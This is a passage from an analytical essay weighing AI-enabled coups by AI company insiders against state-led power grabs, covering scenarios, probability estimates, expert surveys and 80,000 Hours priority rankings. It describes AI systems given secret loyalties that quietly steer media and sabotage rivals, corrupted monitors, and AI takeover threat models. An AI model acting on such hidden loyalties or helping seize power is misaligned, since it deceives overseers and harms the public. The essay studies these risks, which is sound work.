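No family of scenarios is devoted to a coup by company insiders, but people who made their fortunes in AI appear under the third heading, as possible members of a "permanent overclass" whose political power comes from wealth. The author doesn't think such a class could last while the country remains democratic, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond.

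The author worries more about a slide into authoritarian government. AI systems working for the state would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if told to pursue its opponents. Legislatures and courts have also adapted to AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to keep up. The author adds that anyone with sole access to the best models could gain a strong political advantage. That would apply to a company executive as much as to a president, but the examples are about governments. In effect, the post ranks the state-led route above the insider route, though it never compares them directly.

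The author guesses that if AI turns out badly, the most likely form is a hot mess. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in an attack. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so only the companies' own researchers and the national security agencies can use the best ones. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. Nobody in this story sets out to seize power, but the ban gives a few companies and agencies exclusive access to the best AI, which is roughly the position Reeves was in before he began to plot.

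### Why detail makes a story less likely

Writing a scenario is a good way to check whether the steps of an argument fit together. To argue that a hidden loyalty would survive, Kastner had to say what happens when a committee takes away the chief executive's access and when suspicious rivals demand an audit. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They say that describing the whole picture made them notice questions they had missed and sometimes change their minds about how likely something was.

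Each detail added to a scenario is one more thing that has to come true. "A chief executive takes over" is at least as likely as "a chief executive takes over after corrupting his company's AI in August 2027", because the first statement covers every case of the second and many others. Readers often feel that the detailed version is more likely because it is easier to picture. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

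Kastner's story can be divided into six steps, of which he states the first four as assumptions:

1. Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Other people can't reliably check what those goals are.
3. One company gets well ahead of the rest.
4. Its chief executive wants to take over and acts on it.
5. The government steps in too late.
6. The AI's help is enough to turn a hidden loyalty into real power.

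If each of the six steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A reader could therefore find every step likely and still have good reason to bet against the whole story. The total depends heavily on the chance given to each step, ranging from less than 2% at 50% per step to 53% at 90%.

These figures are invented, and the real steps affect one another. Kastner points out that if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure of giving it the right ones. Anyone who grants the first step should perhaps give the second less than 70%. But a company that is well ahead will find it easier to fool its inspectors, so the third step makes the fifth more likely.

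The 12% is also only the chance of this particular story. Kastner calls it one of a few that seem about equally likely to him, and in an earlier draft the chief executive took power by military coup. If the sixth step included a coup as well as quiet influence, and this raised its chance to 90%, the total would be 15%. Multiplication can also make a real danger look negligible. A sceptic who split the same events into twenty steps at 70% each would get less than 0.1%, mostly because there were so many steps.

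A ranking therefore needs to compare the routes at the same level of detail. A reader who has followed Kastner's chief executive for a year and a half may find him more believable than a president who gets a few sentences. The president may still be the more likely danger, because fewer things have to happen in his vignette.

### Objections and replies

Most of the argument over Kastner's story concerns the sixth step. When he posted it on the LessWrong forum, one reader objected that the AI only tilts the media a little and slightly sabotages the chief executive's rivals. The reader doubted that this could multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than about ten, and thought those odds were tiny to begin with. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1%, and a 10% chance to about 53%.

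Kastner replied that the chief executive already has power and prestige, and could take credit for many of AI's benefits. The critic answered that if the chief executive had a 10% chance without any secret loyalty, that would be alarming enough by itself, and the loyalty would be a distraction.

Kastner and the critic also disagreed about how much quiet persuasion can do. The critic compared the AI's position to TikTok's a few years ago, and doubted that TikTok could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power even if it had wanted to. The critic also thought a large shift in power would be obvious to the people losing it. Kastner thought a superintelligent campaign could be far more effective because it could tailor its messages to each person's emotional triggers. Another reader wrote that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, but no evidence that AI could get a particular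 person to do a particular thing.

The critic partly conceded after someone pointed out that *AI 2027* rates its AI as "wildly superhuman" at politics. The critic put the chance that the plan would work with such an AI at more than 50%, but still doubted that an AI merely as good as the best human politicians could do it. Kastner tentatively thought it could, if it also knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. So their disagreement was largely about how capable the AI would be, which a fictional scenario can't establish.

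Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the race ending of *AI 2027*, which seemed most plausible to them and leaves no human in charge. They added the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control, and they say it relies on optimistic assumptions about aligning AI. The committee's victory in that ending therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast that committees are more likely to win than chief executives or presidents.

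The Windows on Theory author finds *AI 2027* more realistic than stories in which an AI suddenly leaps ahead, but now considers its AI takeover less likely. The author argues that when current models misbehave, it is usually because they misread a task or pursue it too eagerly, and that they don't appear to have secret long-term goals. If that continues, Kastner's first step gets easier and his second gets harder, since people could trust AI systems to monitor one another and a chief executive would have to corrupt the monitors too.

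Kastner's reader also asked for a version with several equally strong companies, which none of the four stories covers. The Centre for Future Generations leaves open whether one actor will dominate AI development. Its *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts five scenarios by that question and by how fast AI improves.

The *AI 2027* team has since written about how to avoid such a lead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

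## Probability estimates and surveys

During 2025 three podcast hosts asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled seizure of power really is. Each time he answered for the United States.

| Interviewer | Event | Period | Davidson's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Wiblin | A tiny group seizes control of the US | Not stated | No figure, but he wasn't confident that it was below 1% |
| Gus Docker, July | An AI-enabled coup in the US | Next 30 years | About 10% |
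| Gus Docker, July | The same | Next 5 years | No figure, but he thought there was a risk |
| Daniel Filan, August | The same | Not stated | About 10% |

Wiblin's interview with Davidson for 80,000 Hours came before the other two. Davidson thought a coup probably wouldn't happen, because many people hold some power today and nearly all of them would lose it in a coup, so they have good reason to prevent one. He then told Wiblin that any percentage would be made up, and Wiblin replied that he would put the chance of a coup a fair bit higher than 1%. These remarks are consistent with any estimate from 1% to 50%.

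By July, Davidson was willing to give a figure, 10%, when Docker interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). The transcript is in Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He repeated the figure on AXRP in August, called it "very made up", and said his figure for AI takeover was about the same. Both answers come from the same person a month apart, so the second does not confirm the first. The estimate is also too rough for the difference between 10% and 7% or 15% to matter.

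### What the 10% covers

Davidson told Docker that, ignoring AI and looking only at existing political trends, he would guess around 2% over the same 30 years. That 2% presumably covers seizures of power by presidents, officials and officers, since AI company insiders would have no route to power without advanced AI. AI adds about eight percentage points. Davidson did not divide these between the routes, but he named the companies and the executive branch as "the key threat actors", calling the companies unconstrained and the executive branch poorly constrained.

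History is not much help in checking the 2%, because the answer depends on which countries one counts. The United States has had no successful coup in the 237 years since its Constitution took effect in 1789. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives it a chance of about 11% over the next 30 years. Applied to a hypothetical but plausible pool of 30 stable democracies that have each gone 75 years without a coup, the formula gives each country a 1.3% chance over the same period. Counting every country would give a much higher figure, but mostly because of coups in dictatorships.

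The 30-year figure also doesn't show when the risk would arise. Davidson expects it to appear and be settled within about four years, possibly without an election in between. If the risk were instead the same every year, 10% over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over five years. He thinks democracies could end up much safer from coups than they are now if, by the end of those four years, the AI systems that run the economy, the government and the army are built to maintain a balance of power.

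When Docker pressed him about the next five years, Davidson said he would see no risk on that timescale without the possibility of an intelligence explosion. But he could not rule out that AI research is automated in three years, a few people control superintelligent AI in four, and political capture or robot soldiers follow a year later. Most of his 10% probability could therefore fall within a period of a few years, and when that period comes depends on how fast AI improves.

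Davidson's figure also accounts for the chance that AI never becomes capable enough. If he treats very capable AI within 30 years as nearly certain, a reader who gives it a 50% chance could accept all his other judgements and arrive at about 5%. A different total therefore doesn't imply a different view of how dangerous company executives are compared with presidents.

### How he got there

Filan asked Davidson whether a coup was more likely to come from a head of state or an AI company, and how the risk differed between countries. Davidson answered the part about countries. He thought China and Russia were at "very large risk" of an executive coup in the long run, because their leaders had already completed at least half of the steps, but he gave no number. He also said that in China people would be more likely to call it a cementing of the existing system than a coup, so a forecaster counting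 coups might leave out the cases he considers most likely.

He never gave separate probabilities for the two routes. Earlier in the interview he had said there were considerations "on both sides of the ledger".

Filan then asked why the American figure was 10% rather than higher or lower. Davidson began by saying it was fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI. He also thought it fairly likely that the government could take a lot of control over it if it tried, and that if it didn't, power would stay with companies whose chief executives face few effective checks. Those executives, he said, would probably want somewhat more power than they have. As an example, he said Elon Musk was altering the instructions of the chatbot Grok so that it would promote political views Musk liked.

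Two further steps seemed less likely to him. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as ordering a secret loyalty, which might be a step too far for the person or might come after the world had introduced safeguards. The scheme would then have to work, including the difficult business of getting the loyalty into military systems. Davidson suggested 40% for each of two such steps:

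0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%

He put this at roughly 10%. An exact 10% would require the "fairly likely" conditions to have a combined probability of 0.10 ÷ 0.16, or about 63%, which is close to what three conditions at roughly 85% each would give. The result is sensitive to the two guesses. If each uncertain step has a probability of 30%, their product is 9%, and at 50% each it is 25%.

Both uncertain steps apply to a company executive, since a president would not need a secret loyalty. Davidson gave 10% as the chance of any AI-enabled coup in the United States, but his explanation was mostly about the insider route. He seems to have noticed this as he spoke, adding that the figure should perhaps be higher because there was one route through a company and another through the executive branch, and "maybe you actually just want to add those up".

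His 10% could cover insiders alone, with the probability for presidents added to it, or it could cover both routes, in which case insiders might account for nine of the ten percentage points or only one. He did not say which he meant, and the difference would greatly affect any ranking.

### Adding the routes

Suppose the insider and state-led routes each have a 10% chance of success. The total depends on how they are connected.

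| Connection between the routes | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 19% |
| Never both | 0.10 + 0.10 | 20% |
| Both need an intelligence explosion, which has a 50% chance; each then has a 20% chance | 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) | 18% |
| Four of each route's ten points are joint coups, and otherwise never both | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.04 | 16% |

If each route had the 16% from Davidson's two steps instead, independence would give 29%.

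In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that a political organisation allied with the company that runs the AI would have the best chance of seizing power, and Davidson agreed. He said that political legitimacy, money and the work of superhuman AI reinforce one another, and no single person is likely to start with all three. He also agreed that a president might choose not to enforce the law against a friendly company, allowing it to build up an army of robots.

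If he is right that alliances have the best chance, much of the total probability may belong to neither insider coups nor state-led coups alone. An analyst who counts alliances as insider coups will rank insiders higher than one who counts them as state-led, even if the two agree on every probability. Classifying a coup by the source of the plotters' advantage does not help much with alliances, because the company and the president each bring something the other lacks.

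### What AI researchers have been asked

A survey can show whether Davidson's views are unusual only if its respondents considered the same event. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known series since 2016, surveying researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. That round is now three years old, and its main use here is for comparison with the next one.

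AI Impacts announced that round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so even the newest answers are older than any of Davidson's interviews. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

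It isn't clear how someone who feared a coup should have answered. If a chief executive became dictator of the world, almost everyone would lose power permanently, but a human would still be in charge. One respondent might count this as humanity losing power, while another might think the question was only about AI systems taking over. Respondents weren't asked who would cause the disaster, so their answers don't show whether researchers worry more about executives or presidents. A rise from 5% to 10% could have happened without any change in their opinion of either.

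The same survey shows how much wording can matter. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, yet the answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. A survey that asked about "a coup by an AI company" and "a president using AI to stay in power" would risk a similar problem, because respondents might react more to the word "coup" than to who is seizing power.

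The respondents may also not be representative of everyone invited. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 Sandkühler and colleagues tested for this sort of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Within each group, though, the people most worried about AI may still have been the most willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If nothing is assumed about those who didn't answer, the share of all invited researchers who would give a probability of at least 10% could be anywhere from about 4% to 96%, though the true figure is very unlikely to be near either end.

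Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents staff at the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. This matters especially for the question of insiders, because company staff know more than academics about what a chief executive can order without anyone objecting. But they also work for the executives in question, and many own shares in the company, so including more of them could bias the results. Reporting their answers separately would be most useful.

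### A panel on the concentration of power

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts estimated a more than 10% chance that power centralization would lead to a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Power centralization was one of only five risks, out of 24, that stayed above 10% when the experts assumed pragmatic safeguards.

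The estimate of more than 10% in five years can't be compared directly with Davidson's 10% in thirty, because the two figures are about different events. The five-year figure is for catastrophic outcomes, defined as those that kill more than a million people, cause more than $100 billion of damage, or do intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A loss of $100 billion is roughly a third of one per cent of annual American economic output. An expert could expect AI to enrich a few companies by that much at the public's expense without expecting anyone to seize power.

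The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equally severe, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. It also describes the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not frequencies checked against events.

A little arithmetic shows why that warning is needed. The experts put 18 of the risks at 10% or more and the other six above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least

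1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

The risks overlap a great deal, so the experts' answers do not imply an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe. An AI-assisted coup carried out with autonomous weapons, for example, might count under power centralization, weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than that of the most likely single risk, 21.5%. The answers are therefore compatible with an overall chance of either 21.5% or 89%. People who have to fill in 24 probabilities may also be reluctant to write very small ones, which would raise all of their estimates.

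The experts' choice of priorities avoids some of these problems. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 23.5% named power centralization among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. That is nearly twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random. If all 272 experts answered, only about nine more people chose weapons and cyberattacks than power centralization. This is decent evidence that experts take power centralization seriously, but it is not evidence about insiders, because the category does not separate them from anyone else.

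### Forecasts of when, not who

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In spring 2026 it asked about a benchmark from the research organisation METR, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results.

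The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI result at that success rate was on tasks of one and a half hours, and all three groups expected three to four hours by the end of the year. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still running, so later respondents had a different starting point.

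These forecasts matter for Davidson's estimate because he said he would see no risk within five years without automated AI research. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters should expect the dangerous period to come sooner than someone who agrees with the public. But both routes would probably advance together, and which became feasible first would depend on what sort of progress came first. Better software engineering helps an executive who wants to replace researchers much more than a president who is waiting for robot soldiers.

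The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected an earlier result, and the correction is useful for anyone designing a question about coups. Its post *Introducing LEAP*, which introduces the expert panel, originally gave a 23% probability for a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The institute had actually asked experts to predict the share of panel members who would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched that scenario. It changed the text to say so after a reader's criticism.

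The expected share of a panel that chooses a scenario can differ greatly from the probability that the scenario happens. Suppose everyone is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario in 2030 whatever happens, because its description is vague and some people always see rapid progress. The expected share is then 23%, but there is no chance that a majority will choose it. Suppose instead that there is a 23% chance of progress so obvious that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. The expected share is still 23%, and here it equals the probability that the scenario happens.

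A forecasting question that a panel has to settle by agreement will favour abrupt, visible coups and undercount both gradual ones by presidents and secret ones by executives. If drones surrounded the White House and the president disappeared, nearly everyone on the panel would agree that a coup had taken place. If a president removed one check after another over eight years, the panel might split along party lines, as observers of Venezuela could have done at almost any point before 2020. In Kastner's scenario, where a chief executive takes power secretly, the panel would confidently vote that no coup had happened. It is hard to say whether the gradual or the secret coups would be undercounted more.

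### The many meanings of 10%

Davidson, the median AI researcher and the expert study all used 10%, but they were answering different questions, so the shared figure doesn't show that they independently agreed on the danger. The number 10% is also convenient for anyone who means "unlikely, but much too likely to ignore".

People who have no data tend to start from a number already in front of them and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Davidson's figure for AI takeover may have influenced his similar figure for a coup. The experts in the June 2026 study could see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but an anonymous answer can still be an anchor. When answers converge under those conditions, it may be because someone gave a good argument or because everyone moved towards the middle.

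In a better survey, the same people would estimate the probability of both routes, for one country and by one deadline. They would estimate the chance of an attempt separately from the chance of success, and alliances between a company and a president would have their own category. The survey would also need a criterion for success that works for gradual and hidden coups, such as whether courts, legislators or voters could still remove the person if they tried. If respondents assumed for every estimate that AI research had been automated by a given date, disagreements about AI progress would not affect the comparison.

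Even then, the individual percentages would be guesses, but comparisons between them might be more reliable, because a respondent who overstates every risk by a factor of three will still put the routes in the same order.

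## Problem profiles: how important the risk is judged to be

If a coup has a 10% chance of happening, whether to spend a career on preventing it still depends on how much harm it would do, how many people already work on the problem, and how much one more could achieve. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, weighs all of these when it ranks the world's problems. It now puts extreme power concentration second, just below AI takeover. The ranking is a judgement about where extra people would do the most good, so the second-ranked problem isn't necessarily the second most dangerous.

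### How the ranking works

The four factors in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* are scale, neglectedness, solvability and personal fit. Personal fit differs from reader to reader, so the general ranking rests on the other three. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, from 2017, defines solvability as the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it. Multiplying the three gives a rough value for one more person:

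good from solving the whole problem × share solved by a doubling × (1 ÷ people already working on it)

According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only "tens" work directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. If "tens" means 50, one more person would increase that workforce by 2%, compared with 0.1% for alignment and control.

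The same chapter calls loss of control, power concentration and engineered pandemics "nearly tied". If power concentration is twenty times more neglected than loss of control but only ties with it, its scale multiplied by its solvability must be about a twentieth as large. This inference rests only on rough headcounts, because 80,000 Hours gives power concentration no numerical score. Someone who ranked problems purely by danger could accept all of these judgements and still put power concentration well below AI takeover.

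*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with very little justification. The objection has some force here, because dividing by the number of people working on a problem assumes that the first people in a field make the easiest gains. In a field this new, they may spend their first years working out what the problem is.

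### Near the top, but not yet for most people

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, mainly because of the risk of AI takeover. In June 2025, its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) announced a new entry near the top for AI-enabled power grabs. The entry overlapped with an older one on stable totalitarianism, which had ranked only as an emerging challenge. The staff thought that power grabs might deserve even more attention than AI takeover, given how few people worked on them. They also thought the problem might look less pressing after more research, or might mostly disappear if people dealt with the other problems on the list. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January, extreme power concentration was second.

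Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours gives the problem the highest priority rating, but describes its own depth as "exploratory". It advises most people to bear the risk in mind without working on it directly, because the field has few jobs, she knows of no intervention she would confidently direct many people towards, and clumsy work could do harm. She thinks working on the problem is probably the best option for the few people who are well placed to help.

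As of September 2025 she knew of one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. The profile still gave that figure a year later, so it may be well out of date. The 80,000 Hours career guide puts annual spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion, though a year's total spending isn't really comparable with a single public grant round.

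The gap could also close quickly. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, replied to the profile that the risk seemed equal to or greater than AI takeover. The grantmaker invited applications for funding and hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on it in 2027. With 500 people in the field instead of 50, the twentyfold advantage in neglectedness would shrink to twofold. (Coefficient Giving has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, so their similar views may not be independent.)

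### From power grabs to power concentration

The first version of the profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, was a short page from April 2025 that drew mostly on Forethought's report. It described three paths:

- AI developers seize control, through secret loyalties in widely used systems or by using powerful internal systems to gather wealth and resources
- a military leader, or possibly a foreign government, gains control of an army's AI
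- political leaders use AI to entrench themselves, for example through surveillance of the opposition

Developers came first, but nothing on the page indicated that the order was a ranking.

Hadshar's December 2025 rewrite for 80,000 Hours widens the subject to three dynamics that could concentrate power: power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", which means damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. The insider coup is now one of several types of power grab, and is treated as a possible step towards extreme power concentration rather than the final outcome.

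The new version makes the insider coup less central, but it gives the ordinary business of AI companies a larger part. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company whose AI did much of that work could earn trillions. Governments might then serve such companies, their main taxpayers, instead of voters. People might also rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, perhaps only because nobody thought carefully about how the training would skew their advice. Either could happen without any executive plotting it.

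Economic forces could also favour states. Hadshar thinks a company or country could dominate by outgrowing everyone else only if it started with more than half of world output and kept its technology from spreading. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output. Walmart has the highest revenue of any company, equivalent to about 0.6% of world output.

If a country with a quarter of the world economy doubled in size relative to everyone else each year, it would reach half of the world economy in about a year and a half. A company of Walmart's relative size would need a little over seven years at the same rate, though this comparison is rough because revenue and national output measure different things. But a president would still have to remove the checks on presidential power to control the country's wealth personally, while the head of a company that had replaced most of its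 staff with AI might already control the company's wealth.

The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which of the three dynamics matters most. When Hadshar announced the rewrite, she described another disagreement, among people who mostly fear deliberate power-seeking. Some worry mainly about the chief executive of an AI company taking over the world, and others about a head of state doing so. She gave no numbers and asked readers not to treat her profile as a consensus view.

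The change of title may be partly tactical, so it is poor evidence that 80,000 Hours now considers coups less likely. The profile advises people in the field to use less adversarial language, for example "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

### Power without a coup

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 18 December 2025, Hadshar said she was very concerned about military power grabs, but she also expected messier changes, more continuous with present-day politics, to matter a lot. She said organisations with much better AI than everyone else might turn the public against their opponents, or offer rivals something they wanted in return for being left alone. She did not mainly imagine these organisations building robot armies.

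Qureshi found it hard to believe that Americans would give up political rights that their predecessors had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep the vote. In her example, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best state handouts wins. Most people are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what the public believes.

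AI company insiders could be among those oligarchs, but their advantage would come from controlling AI, and they would not have overthrown anyone. Two analysts who expect the same future could therefore disagree about how much of the danger comes from insiders, if one cares about coups and the other about who makes the decisions.

Gradual change can still be deliberate. Qureshi asked Hadshar whether bad actors worried her more than impersonal economic forces. Hadshar was unsure how clear the distinction was, but said that if she had to choose, she was more worried about powerful people working strategically towards this outcome, and she thought we would probably end up in that world.

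Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, so many people should resist it, but Hadshar gave several reasons why they might fail. Events could move faster than institutions, and people might not be able to tell a permanent shift of power from ordinary corruption. A war or mass unemployment could distract them. AI could also make many of today's elite rich enough to stop objecting.

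Because she doesn't know which danger will be largest, she prefers measures that would help against several, such as providing public tools for checking facts and forecasting events, and giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as the executive branch, access to the best AI. Tests for secret loyalties are also useful, but mainly against one kind of coup. Her preference makes sense for anyone unsure whether company executives or presidents pose the greater risk, since better-informed courts and journalists could expose either.

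### How bad a human takeover would be

When Davidson introduced Forethought's report in April 2025, he called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. He thought that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, its neglectedness would make a strong case for working on it. The headcounts partly support this. If the two risks were equally likely and equally easy to reduce, an extra person would have twice as much impact on a problem that was a tenth as bad but twenty times as neglected. If 100 people already worked in the smaller field, there would be no such advantage.

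Davidson (2025) had earlier argued, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, that an AI system that seized power might use it better than a person would. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note. He starts from the claim that AI systems are already more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution often rewarded human selfishness, while developers can monitor an AI closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour.

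However, most people would never seize power, so the comparison should be between the character of the humans and AIs that would, rather than between the average person and the average AI. Davidson first suggests that this might count against AI, because people know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what humans value.

An example with invented scores shows how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with higher scores meaning better values. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI systems that take over therefore have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

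Davidson doubts there is such a simple cut-off. Whether someone seizes power depends more on respect for the law and other people's freedom than on what they ultimately want. Developers might fail to teach an AI that respect but still give it decent aims. The people most likely to seize power, by contrast, are probably self-obsessed and manipulative, and humans are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge. He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make enormous mistakes, though one who followed an AI's advice might avoid them.

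On balance, he leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but he gave two arguments against this view. A secure human ruler with unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat people. Future AI systems may also get much more of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity, and less from people who reward kindness, so they might use the future for something almost worthless to humans.

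Readers on LessWrong challenged *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought the arguments suggested that human takeover would be better in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. Another said that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended, and that an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct.

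A third reader replied that nobody has ever held enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed other people, and a ruler who could replace them with AI might not. The reader who had raised extinction answered that most human desires, even the desire to be feared, involve other people, so a dictator would probably want to keep some alive. As long as people survive, a better society remains possible. This seems to me the best reason to consider a human takeover less bad than an AI takeover, but it applies only if the AI would kill everyone.

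Davidson's comparison doesn't separate executives from presidents. A chief executive who orders a secret loyalty has to plan a deception from the start, while a president may drift into dictatorship through steps that each seem defensible. The executives who go through with it may be worse people on average than such presidents, but this is speculation. When Qureshi asked Hadshar whether companies or governments deserved more trust if society had to choose, Hadshar said there was no robust answer. She thought some people would prefer Google as dictator of the world because it seems more competent, while others would prefer the US government because it represents people and faces stronger checks.

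The arguments that a takeover could last a very long time also give little reason to treat an insider coup as several times worse than a state-led one in the same country. Hadshar points out that rival powers helped bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no such rivals, its AI could preserve a dead ruler's wishes, and strikes would achieve nothing if machines did all the work. Each of these points depends on how good the regime's AI is and how much of the world the regime controls.

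### Whether a coup would prevent an AI takeover

Davidson argues that coups would be worth working on even if they were a tenth as bad as AI takeover. One reply on LessWrong was that much of the danger of AI takeover comes from competition, which pushes developers to hurry, so a coup that ended the competition might prevent something much worse. On these assumptions, a coup that destroyed a tenth of the future's value would be an improvement whenever the chance of losing everything to AI was otherwise above 10%.

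The table below gives four possible cases with invented probabilities. It assumes that a human takeover reduces the future's value by 10% and an AI takeover reduces it by 100%, so the expected loss from a coup is 0.1 + 0.9*q*, where *q* is the chance that an AI takeover follows.

| Effect of the coup | Chance of AI takeover without a coup | Chance after a coup | Expected loss without a coup | Expected loss with a coup |
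|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the danger completely | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Halves it | 20% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Ends it, but AI was already fairly safe | 5% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Makes it worse | 20% | 30% | 20% | 37% |

Much of the discussion that followed was about which case is most realistic. One reply agreed that little danger of AI takeover might remain after a successful coup, but partly because the coup would show that the AI was already safe. An AI capable of seizing a country would have done so and then handed the country to its human master. This is the third case, in which the coup itself does not reduce the danger.

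The same reply gave a reason to fear the fourth case. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader could not easily use human staff to supervise the AI and would have to trust it with enormous power. Another participant noted that a coup would end competition within one country but not between countries. If the AI later discarded the human ruler, the coup would really have been an AI takeover.

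Davidson replied that measures against coups don't usually make AI takeover more likely, and that it is better to judge each measure separately. For example, testing AI systems for hidden loyalties could expose a plot by an executive or by the AI itself. But a measure that spread dangerous capabilities to more developers could help against coups while worsening a race between them. People who think human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover should be especially careful with measures like that.

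### Coups in weaker states

The importance of a coup also depends on whether one counts mainly the people it harms directly or its effect on the long-term future. On a humanitarian view, a massacre is just as terrible in a poor, weak country as in a rich, powerful one. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI that helped similar rulers take or keep power could cause immense suffering without threatening the rest of the world.

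80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations because there could be so many of them. On that view, the worst coup would be one that let a few people control the future permanently. 80,000 Hours says that a power grab in the United States or China could lead to world dominance if that country also led in AI. A coup in a small state would matter much less by this standard, unless it spread or helped a leading power.

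The choice between these views can change how insiders rank. Soldiers have often found it easy to seize power in weaker states. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Most such countries have no frontier AI project, so their presidents and military officers are the main domestic threat. Company insiders have their own route to power only in countries with frontier AI companies. An analyst who adds up the suffering from coups everywhere will tend to rank state-led coups higher, while one concerned with the long-term future will look mostly at the few countries where a coup by insiders is a serious possibility.

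### Arguments against making it a priority

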